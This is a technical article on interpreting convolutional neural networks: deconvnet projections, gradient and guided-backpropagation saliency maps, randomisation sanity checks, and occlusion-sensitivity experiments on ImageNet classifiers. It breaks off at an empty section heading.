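# Visualisation and transformation analysis of convolutional neural networks

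## What a convolutional network computes and the two ways of studying it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-processing model whose layers slide small learned filters across a picture. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer gives a score for every category the network can assign. Training adjusts the filters' values over many labelled images until the scores agree with the labels. The trained network classifies photographs well, but it consists of millions of numbers whose roles are unexplained. Researchers use two families of methods to try to explain how it works. Visualisation makes pictures of what a given part of the network responds to. Transformation analysis alters the input in a known way, such as by shifting or darkening it, and measures how the network's internal responses change.

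The founding studies date from the years when CNNs led computer vision. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) put that period at roughly 2012 to 2020 in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*. Since 2021, transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have replaced CNNs in much of the field.

### From pixels to class scores

Researchers did much of the early analysis on AlexNet, the network that opened this period. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented it in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on the subset of ImageNet used in the annual ImageNet competition, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The full ImageNet collection has over 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. A variant of AlexNet won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for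 the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose true label is not among the network's five best guesses, and top-1 error counts only the first guess.

AlexNet takes in a colour image, a grid of pixels with one number each for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 learned numbers called weights. To apply a filter, the network lays it over an 11 × 11 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The network then moves the filter four pixels along, a step called the stride, and repeats the calculation. The grid of results, one per position, is the filter's feature map, or channel. Researchers use "unit" for a whole channel or for one position in it, and "activation" for the number a unit outputs.

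Every position in a feature map uses the same weights, and this saves a great deal. The arithmetic appears in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes. An image 227 pixels wide has room for (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 filter positions in each direction, so the first layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 outputs. With separate weights for each output the layer would need about 105.7 million parameters. With shared weights it needs 34,944. (The 2012 paper gives the image width as 224, which cannot be right as it stands, since (224 − 11)/4 + 1 is not a whole number. The notes' author guesses at three pixels of padding that the paper does not mention.)

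Each result then passes through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution. Krizhevsky and colleagues preferred ReLU because it speeds up training. Their four-layer trial network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLU than with the older tanh function. Some layers are followed by max pooling, which takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a feature map and moves two positions at a time, roughly halving the map's width.

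Each later convolutional layer does the same with the feature maps of the layer below instead of the three colour planes. Five convolutional layers and a final pooling step produce a 6 × 6 × 256 grid of numbers. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn these numbers into 1,000 scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

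A unit deep in the stack depends on more of the image than a unit near the bottom. Its receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it, and the size follows from the filter widths and strides. A first-layer unit covers 11 pixels in each direction. Pooling combines three neighbours that lie 4 pixels apart, which gives 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels, and leaves positions 8 pixels apart. A second-layer filter spans five of those, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, list the receptive fields and spacings for a near copy of AlexNet:

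| Layer | Filters | Width of feature map | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing of positions (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 | 55 | 11 × 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5 × 5 | 27 | 51 × 51 | 8 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 13 | 99 × 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 13 | 131 × 131 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3 × 3 | 13 | 163 × 163 | 16 |
| Final pooling | none | 6 | 195 × 195 | 32 |

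By the final pooling step a single unit can depend on nearly three quarters of the image.

### Why the deeper filters need special methods

A first-layer filter is a tiny colour picture, 11 pixels square, so anyone can print all 96 and look at them. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) noted in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that these filters show oriented edges and pairs of opposed colours. A second-layer filter can't be viewed this way because it is a 5 × 5 grid with 48 numbers at each point, each a weight on a different first-layer feature map. (It covers 48 maps instead of all 96 because Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two graphics cards.) By the fifth layer the weights apply to combinations of combinations of features, with ReLUs and pooling in between, so printing them would tell a person almost nothing.

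Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took this gap as their starting point in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wrote that researchers commonly visualised features but mostly stopped at the first layer, and that without an understanding of how the networks work, the search for better ones came down to trial and error. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) still listed what exactly the filters have learned among the field's main concerns.

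Visualisation addresses that question by finding what excites a given unit. Girshick and colleagues used a very simple method. They treated one unit as an object detector, computed its activation on about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions that scored highest. Some units in AlexNet's final pooling layer responded most strongly to people or text, and others to dot patterns or shiny reflections. However, a cropped region doesn't show which part of it drove the activation. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet picks out structure within the crop by running the network's operations in reverse to project one activation back to pixels.

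Transformation analysis is the study of which changes to the input leave a unit's activation unchanged and which alter it predictably. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes one of the earliest such tests on deep networks. The experimenters set an activation threshold for each hidden unit based on its responses to random inputs. They then transformed inputs that had put the unit above its threshold, and counted the unit as invariant if its activation stayed above the threshold.

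The two questions overlap somewhat. Girshick and colleagues displayed several top regions instead of averaging them, partly to learn which variations do not affect a unit's activation. But the regions in such a gallery differ in pose, lighting, background and much else at once, so a gallery of dog faces cannot show how far a face may turn before the activation drops. A controlled rotation can show this, but it will not on its own reveal that the unit responds to dog faces. Zeiler and Fergus did both kinds of study in the same paper. Alongside the deconvnet pictures, they shifted, rotated and resized five images and tracked how the network's features changed.

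### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, g for a transformation such as a shift by three pixels, gx for the transformed image, and φ(x) for the activations that the network computes from x at some layer. The representation φ is *invariant* to g if, for every image x,

φ(gx) = φ(x).

It is *equivariant* to g if there is a map M_g such that, for every image x,

φ(gx) = M_g φ(x).

Invariance is the special case in which M_g changes nothing. The notation comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which uses ≈ instead of the equals sign. In that paper's definition, the same M_g has to work for all images and should be simple, for example linear. Otherwise any φ that loses no information would count as equivariant, since one could always invert φ to recover the image, apply g, and apply φ again. M_g need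 not resemble g. When it does, for example when rotating the image rotates the feature map in the same way, *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the narrower term "same-equivariance".

For example, a filter [1,2] can slide along the one-dimensional signal [0,0,3,0,0,0] with a stride of one and no bias. The first position gives 1×0 + 2×0 = 0, the second gives 1×0 + 2×3 = 6, the third gives 1×3 + 2×0 = 3, and the full response is [0,6,3,0,0]. If the signal shifts right by one pixel, to [0,0,0,3,0,0], the response also shifts right by one, to [0,0,6,3,0], so the feature map is equivariant to this shift. The map's maximum, 6, and mean, 1.8, stay the same, so these global summaries are invariant to it.

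Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give a short general proof that shifting an image shifts its feature map by the same amount. For an image f and a filter ψ, the response at position x is Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x). Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Substituting y + t for y turns the sum into Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the original response at position x − t, so the whole feature map has moved by t. A ReLU preserves this property because it acts on each number separately.

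Shifting the 3 to the edge of the input does change the maximum. With the 3 at the far left, the input is [3,0,0,0,0,0] and the response is [3,0,0,0,0]. The maximum falls from 6 to 3 because the filter no longer has a position where its second weight lines up with the 3. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore state the result for shifts with an exception for "boundary and sampling effects". Sampling effects arise where strides and pooling keep only some positions.

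The proof does not extend to rotations or reflections. Mirroring the original signal gives [0,0,0,3,0,0] (the same numbers as after the shift, since the signal is a single spike), and the response is [0,0,6,3,0]. This does not match the mirror image of the original response, [0,0,3,6,0]. But a layer might also contain the reversed filter, [2,1]. That filter's response to the original signal is [0,3,6,0,0], and the mirror image of this is [0,0,6,3,0], the same as the first filter's response to the mirrored signal. The pair of feature maps is therefore equivariant to mirroring, with an M_g that mirrors both maps and swaps them. Cohen and Welling make the same point about rotation: if an ordinary CNN happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant even though the individual maps are not. The architecture does not force a network to learn such copies, so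 researchers have to measure whether it has.

*Geometric* transformations, such as shifts, rotations, scalings and flips, move things within the image. *Photometric* transformations, such as changes in brightness, contrast, colour or lighting, change pixel values but not positions. Equivariance and invariance are defined the same way for both, and *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) applies these definitions to colour. In the small example, doubling the brightness of the signal doubles the response to [0,12,6,0,0]. The response is therefore equivariant to this change too, but its maximum, which was invariant to the shift, also doubles. Adding 1 to every pixel instead adds 3 to every response, whereas the responses of a filter whose weights sum to zero, such as [−1,1], would stay the same. Invariance must always be stated for a particular transformation, because a network that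 is invariant to one may not be invariant to another.

### Why some invariance helps and too much hurts

A classifier should still recognise a dog in a photograph if the dog stands further to the left or the light is dimmer. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet to handle both kinds of change through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the images. For geometric changes, they cut random 224 × 224 patches from 256 × 256 images and also used the patches' mirror images. This enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, and without it the network overfitted badly. For photometric changes, they randomly varied each image's red, green and blue intensities along the main directions of colour variation in ImageNet, which lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

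Invariance alone is easy to achieve, though. A function that outputs the same number for every image is invariant but useless, because features also have to distinguish between different things. Later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer discards. In the example, the maximum of 6 does not show where the spike was. For this reason, Cohen and Welling consider equivariance the more useful property inside a deep network. If the outputs of the units for eyes, nose and mouth did not depend on position, no later layer could detect whether the parts were arranged as a face.

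In the early 2010s many researchers suspected that the large pooling regions in CNNs had wiped out fine position. Long and colleagues tested this on their near copy of AlexNet. They replaced each 16 × 16 patch of a picture with an average of the patches whose features at a chosen layer matched it best, drawn from a database of at least a million patches per layer. The tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat reappeared in their proper places, whereas features that kept no position within their receptive fields would have produced a jumble. The eyes changed colour and shape and the fur came from assorted animals, more so at deeper layers. In a second test, a linear classifier had to name marked points on objects, such as a cat's left eye. With fourth-layer features it averaged 56% over twenty categories, against 51% for the best setting of SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor. The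 network's middle layers evidently tolerated changes in appearance while keeping position far more precisely than a receptive field of 131 pixels would suggest.

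## Tracing an activation back to the pixels of a real image

The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus goes further than showing cropped image regions. It works backwards from one activation in one photograph, layer by layer, to produce an image. Deconvolutional networks were first developed to learn features without labels, but this one is not trained and applies the trained CNN's filters in reverse.

### Running the network in reverse

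The photograph first goes forward through the CNN. At every max-pooling step, the program records the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The experimenter then chooses one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and passes the result down through three operations.

If the layer has pooling, the deconvnet begins by unpooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so it has no exact inverse. The deconvnet puts each value back in the position recorded by its switch and fills the other positions with zeros. Next it applies a ReLU, because the forward feature maps never contain negative numbers and their reconstruction shouldn't either. Finally it convolves the result with the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally (the transposed filters). This spreads each value over the patch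 it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights. The output is a reconstruction of the layer below, and the deconvnet repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels.

In the example from the previous section, the filter [1,2] gave the response [0,6,3,0,0] to the signal [0,0,3,0,0,0]. Suppose a pooling step keeps the larger number from each pair of positions and drops the odd one out at the end. It outputs [6,3], and its switches point to positions 2 and 3. To trace the 6, we set the 3 to zero. Unpooling gives [0,6,0,0,0], the ReLU changes nothing, and the transposed filter adds 1 × 6 to pixel 2 and 2 × 6 to pixel 3. The projection is [0,6,12,0,0,0]. Its peak is at pixel 3, where the spike was, but pixel 2 is also nonzero, although it was zero in the input, because the projection takes its pattern from the filter and only its position from the image, through the switch.

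Projections from a real network mix the image and the weights in the same way. Because the switches come from one photograph, the result looks like a small piece of that photograph with some structures stronger than others. The main dispute later was over how much of the result comes from the photograph and how much from what the network has learned.

### The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation

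Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reached almost the same procedure from calculus. (They also generated class images by optimisation, which needs no photograph.) Let S_c(I) be the network's score for class c on image I. Near a given photograph I₀, a linear function approximates the score:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Each element of w gives the rate at which the score changes when one colour value of one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, which training also uses to compute derivatives, finds all of w in a single backward pass. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute value of w across the three colour planes.

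These maps could roughly locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Using a network trained only on image labels, they got a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which had fuller supervision, had an error of 29.9%.

The same paper compares the gradient with the deconvnet layer by layer. Both methods go back through a convolution by convolving with the flipped filter. Both go back through max pooling by sending the signal only to the position that held the maximum, which the deconvnet records in a switch. They differ only at the ReLU. The gradient method sets the backward signal to zero wherever the unit's forward input was negative, because the ReLU's output is flat in that range. The deconvnet doesn't use the forward input and sets the backward signal to zero wherever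 that signal is negative.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a third rule because they had built a CNN with no max pooling, only convolutions with a stride of two. Such a network has no switches. The deconvnet still produced clear patterns for its first three layers, even without a photograph, but failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher ones. Their guided backpropagation stops the signal if either the forward input or the backward signal is negative. Four units are enough to show how the rules differ:

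| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Backward signal from above | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Passed down by the gradient | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off, so it contributed nothing to the activation under study, yet the deconvnet passes its 4 down. Unit 3 was on and lowered the activation. Only the gradient, the one true derivative among the three results, keeps that information. Guided backpropagation keeps only the units that were on and raised the activation.

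To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 × 2 max pooling to their trained network so that the deconvnet had switches to use. They also tested a standard network trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation gave the sharper pictures in both networks. The researchers judged sharpness by eye, and a sharper picture does not necessarily represent the network more accurately.

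### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a network much like AlexNet. They took a random selection of feature maps from layers 2 to 5, found each map's nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images, and projected each activation separately back to pixels. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges combined with particular colours. Third-layer maps responded to textures such as mesh, and one responded to text. Fourth-layer maps were more class-specific, with one responding to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Fifth-layer maps responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

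For one fifth-layer map, the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common, but their projections showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in front. A person looking only at the patches would have focused on the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also found that covering the part of a photograph that appeared in a projection sharply reduced the map's activity.

They also made projections at eight epochs (passes through the training images) during training, from the 1st to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers only developed after 40 to 50, which Zeiler and Fergus took as a reason to train networks until they have fully converged. Some projections changed abruptly between epochs because a different photograph had come to activate the feature map most strongly, so an abrupt change does not necessarily mean that the filter changed suddenly.

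The pictures also helped to find faults. AlexNet's first-layer filters, which can be viewed directly, covered very fine and very coarse detail with little in between. Viewing the second layer required the deconvnet, and the projections contained aliasing artefacts, which are distortions that arise when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus attributed these artefacts to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7. The new second-layer projections were free of the artefacts, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead".

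Classification also improved. For a single network, top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% in Zeiler and Fergus's replication of AlexNet to 16.5%, and top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. But the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and dense connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's were sparse. Zeiler and Fergus did not report a network with the first-layer changes alone, so we can't tell how much of the 1.6-point drop in top-5 error came from fixing the problems seen in the visualisations.

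### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture can look convincing without depending on the network. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training, gave them outlines strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. They therefore proposed destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the picture changed.

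Their main experiment used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, working from the class scores down towards the pixels, and recomputed the pictures after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and images of clothing. To compare the pictures, they used several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

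As Adebayo and colleagues randomised more of the network's weights, the gradient changed. So did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and adds them into a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation showed no change, however much of the network they randomised. With methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible through several stages. The rank correlation for these methods stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but dropped to zero almost at once when they were included.

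A second test randomised the training labels instead. The networks had to memorise the labels, and they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation's pictures did change, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, so an analyst looking at one would have had no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing general about digits.

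They did not describe testing the deconvnet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review, credits them with finding that it fails.

### Why the pictures resemble the photograph

The direct evidence on the deconvnet comes from Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They noticed that in VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation each give nearly the same picture whichever class score they start from, while the gradient gives a different picture for each class.

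Their explanation starts with a simple network that has one convolutional layer with random weights, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer. An example is a patch of two pixels, (3,0), with four filters, (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). Only (1,1) and (1,−1) respond positively. Their sum, (2,0), points in the same direction as the patch, whereas all four filters sum to zero.

Guided backpropagation adds up only the filters that responded, each with a positive weight. With enough random filters, the parts that don't point along the patch cancel, leaving the patch itself. Repeating this across the image reproduces the photograph, regardless of the class. The gradient also uses only the filters that responded, but it gives them negative weights as often as positive ones, so the patch cancels too and the result is noise. Without pooling, the deconvnet also produces noise, because it includes the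 filters that did not respond. With max pooling, the switches mostly select the filters that responded, because the largest value in a neighbourhood is usually a positive response, and the deconvnet begins to behave like guided backpropagation. The selection is imperfect, which may explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures.

Small filters are essential to this. Nie and colleagues estimate that a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters on a colour image needs at most on the order of a thousand filters to recover each patch with an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once, and in their experiments one with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

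For trained weights, which are not random, the argument relies more on experiment. In the randomly initialised VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat. In the trained network, they kept the cat's main features and dropped some of the background. Nie and colleagues describe this as partial image recovery, in which the trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and the backward pass redraws the rest. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same.

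They also loaded trained weights into only part of the network. With guided backpropagation, trained convolutional layers under random fully connected layers gave nearly the same picture as the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the picture blurry. This is hard to reconcile with the report by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation does not change at all when weights are randomised. In VGG-16, at least, the picture depends mainly on the learned weights in the convolutional layers and hardly on those in the layers that choose the class.

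Most of this evidence concerns class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus projected individual feature maps. Their gallery also shows the nine images that activated each map most strongly, which is information the backward pass does not supply. If all nine contain dog faces, the map has some connection with dog faces even if the projection only redraws edges. The projection's own contribution is to pick out structure within each image, and the evidence for that is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Mahendran and Vedaldi in which some backpropagation methods discriminated poorly between neurons. The grass example and the covering experiment support the deconvnet, but they are a handful of chosen cases.

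### Disputes over the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the randomisation test measures what it seems to. They first replaced the regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but it clearly beat the gradient on this one. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards in proportion to each unit's contribution. Several of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but their arguments can be checked independently.

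One argument is that noise passes the test. SSIM includes a term for how two patches vary together, and that term is near zero for two unrelated noise patterns, so a method that output random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so some of the gradient's success may be unrelated to the learned weights.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of smooth lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate picture should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one activation is ten times as large as another and its contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3% chance that the smaller one contributes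 more. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely alter the class scores. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's pictures but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the original task as a possible confounder and constructs other tasks, on which it found that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method tested that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, which fits the idea that the altered ReLU rule is responsible.

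*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the image-recovery theory to LRP and related methods, which all discard negative terms as they work back through the layers. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a one-layer random network this brings the result closer to the input. The proof doesn't require Gaussian weights, only weights that favour no direction. The researchers also tested Binder and colleagues' explanation by tracing only the weakest tenth of the nonzero activations in a layer. From the higher layers, the picture was the same as for the strongest tenth, so large activations cannot fully explain the pictures. Deleting most of the weights in the upper layers, instead of randomising them, did spoil the pictures.

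These replies weaken the case for the gradient more than they strengthen the case for guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues changed the class score and the predicted label in a trained network, without randomising any weights, and guided backpropagation's picture still barely changed. Noise might exaggerate how much the gradient changes in such a test, but it can't explain why guided backpropagation changes so little. Guided backpropagation can mark regions that matter to the network, as the blurring experiment showed, and still be unable to show why the network chose one class over another.

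### What the pictures can still be used for

Finding what distinguishes one class from another calls for a method that responds to the class, such as the gradient or Grad-CAM. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are better suited to showing which parts of a photograph get through the convolutional layers. The aliasing diagnosis was an example of this second use. It concerned the first two layers, and the artefacts disappeared after a change to the architecture, so the diagnosis does not depend on the pictures explaining any classification.

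Zheng and colleagues propose similar uses. They argue that the pictures show the input information a network uses, not how important each pixel is. In one example, VGG-16 mistook a magnifying glass for a tub. When they started the backward pass from successively higher layers, colour and background faded, and a drain-like shape and a human figure came to dominate the pictures. They also fed guided-backpropagation pictures back into a small-image classifier with 92.47% accuracy. The original classification was more likely to be right when the picture alone led to much the same decision as the photograph.

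The informative part of the trained network's picture is its difference from the photograph, which shows what the layers have filtered out. Calling the picture "information the network uses" still overstates what it shows, because a random network produces an even more complete copy of the photograph without using it for anything.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that researchers now use attributions (scores for how much each input or unit contributed) to correct image models and to locate circuits in language models, as well as to make pictures for people to look at, so an insensitive method can make a whole procedure go wrong. The paper treats the backward pass of the gradient or LRP as a set of weighted routes through the network. Comparing these routes can separate a trained network from a randomised one even when their pictures look alike, so some of the insensitivity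 seems to arise when the routes are added up into a single picture.

Recent papers still use the randomisation test but claim less for it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. Its own method, SplitLRP, did poorly because its maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last VGG-16 layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a given task.

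*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, shows why the randomisation test is worth repeating on each new network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, produced substantially different maps when they randomised the labels. In *FedXCrop*, which used 40 photographs from four apple classes, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last feature block were randomised. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were randomised too. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 when the classifier alone was randomised. SmoothGrad also pointed at the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, so choosing between them by that score would have favoured the method that depended less on what the classifier had learned.

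## Covering part of the image

Occlusion sensitivity only runs the network forwards, whereas the gradient and the deconvnet work backwards from an activation. The experimenter covers part of a photograph, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. This works on any classifier, even one whose weights are unavailable.

### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

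Write x for the image, f for a plain grey image, s for the class probability, and m for a mask that is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. The covered image, pixel by pixel, is

x̄ = x(1 − m) + f m,

and the occlusion map shows s(x) − s(x̄) for each position of the square. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a 29-pixel square three pixels at a time over an image 224 pixels wide. That gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 runs of the network for one photograph.

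One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the label became "tennis ball". For most other positions of the square, the label stayed "Pomeranian".

In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. The classifier was therefore using information from other feature maps. The fully connected layers combine all the maps, so the one with the largest activation need not have the largest effect on the class score. Text also appears on shop signs and packets, so a strong response to it may do little to distinguish a car from other objects. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, while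 the classifier was sensitive to the dog. A deconvnet projection of the strongest map can therefore show accurately what the network detected but reveal little about how the network classified the image.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects, but three photographs are too few to show that it usually does. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found an apparent exception. Obscuring the spoon in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" lowered the score more than obscuring the jar of sauce. When they looked through some of ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures, spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

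### The same part in five dogs

Nothing in a CNN explicitly matches the left eye of one dog with the left eye of another. To test whether the network does so implicitly, Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i, let ε_i be the layer's feature vector before covering minus the vector after. They kept only the sign of each element and counted the places where two images' signs differed, a count known as the Hamming distance H:

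Δ = Σ_{i≠j} H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j)).

Suppose a layer has four features, and covering the left eye changes them by (3, −1, 0, 2) in one dog and by (1, −4, 0, −1) in another. The signs are (+, −, 0, +) and (+, −, 0, −), which differ in one place out of four. A low score means that covering the part has a consistent effect across dogs. The published scores are means:

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
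|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes score well below the random parts, though the error ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap. By layer 7, the difference has nearly disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds.

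Five images make only ten pairs, and each image belongs to four of them, so one odd photograph would affect 40% of the comparisons. Position is also a possible confound. Fifth-layer features keep their positions, and the left eye is in roughly the same place in every frontal portrait, so covering it affects the same positions each time. If the random patches were more scattered, this alone could have raised their score. The result fits the idea that the network matches parts, but there is much better evidence for it in the test by Long and colleagues, in which a classifier named marked points on objects from twenty categories.

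### Patch size and redundant evidence

The map depends on the width of the square, which the user chooses. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six widths from 10 to 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and chooses 35 by appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the width on a photograph of a lit match, and the area marked as evidence grew with the square. In an example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large.

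Maps made with small and large squares differ in more than resolution. A network is nonlinear, so the effect of covering two regions together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it can detect at least one eye, and 0.1 otherwise. Covering either eye with a small square leaves the probability at 0.9, but a square wide enough to cover both lowers it to 0.1.

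Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how common such redundancy is. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred or blacked out most of the patches. They then searched for small sets of visible patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of a VGG network. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image. Their widest search found two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common for 18% of photographs, and for 31% if the sets could share one patch. (The same paper also gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per photograph, which doesn't fit with its figure of 79% having only one. A later account, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), gives about 30% for sets that may share a patch, based on 5,000 photographs.)

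If a photograph has two such sets, a square that covers one leaves the other intact, so the map may be blank over a region that would be enough on its own. A blank area means that the network doesn't need that region when the rest of the image is visible, though it may still use it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes sufficient pixels, necessary pixels and "adjustment" pixels, which belong to neither group but are needed to restore the original confidence. A sliding square mainly finds necessary regions. To find several sufficient ones in the same image, a researcher needs a search like Shitole and colleagues' or the tool in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023).

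### Letting an optimiser choose the mask

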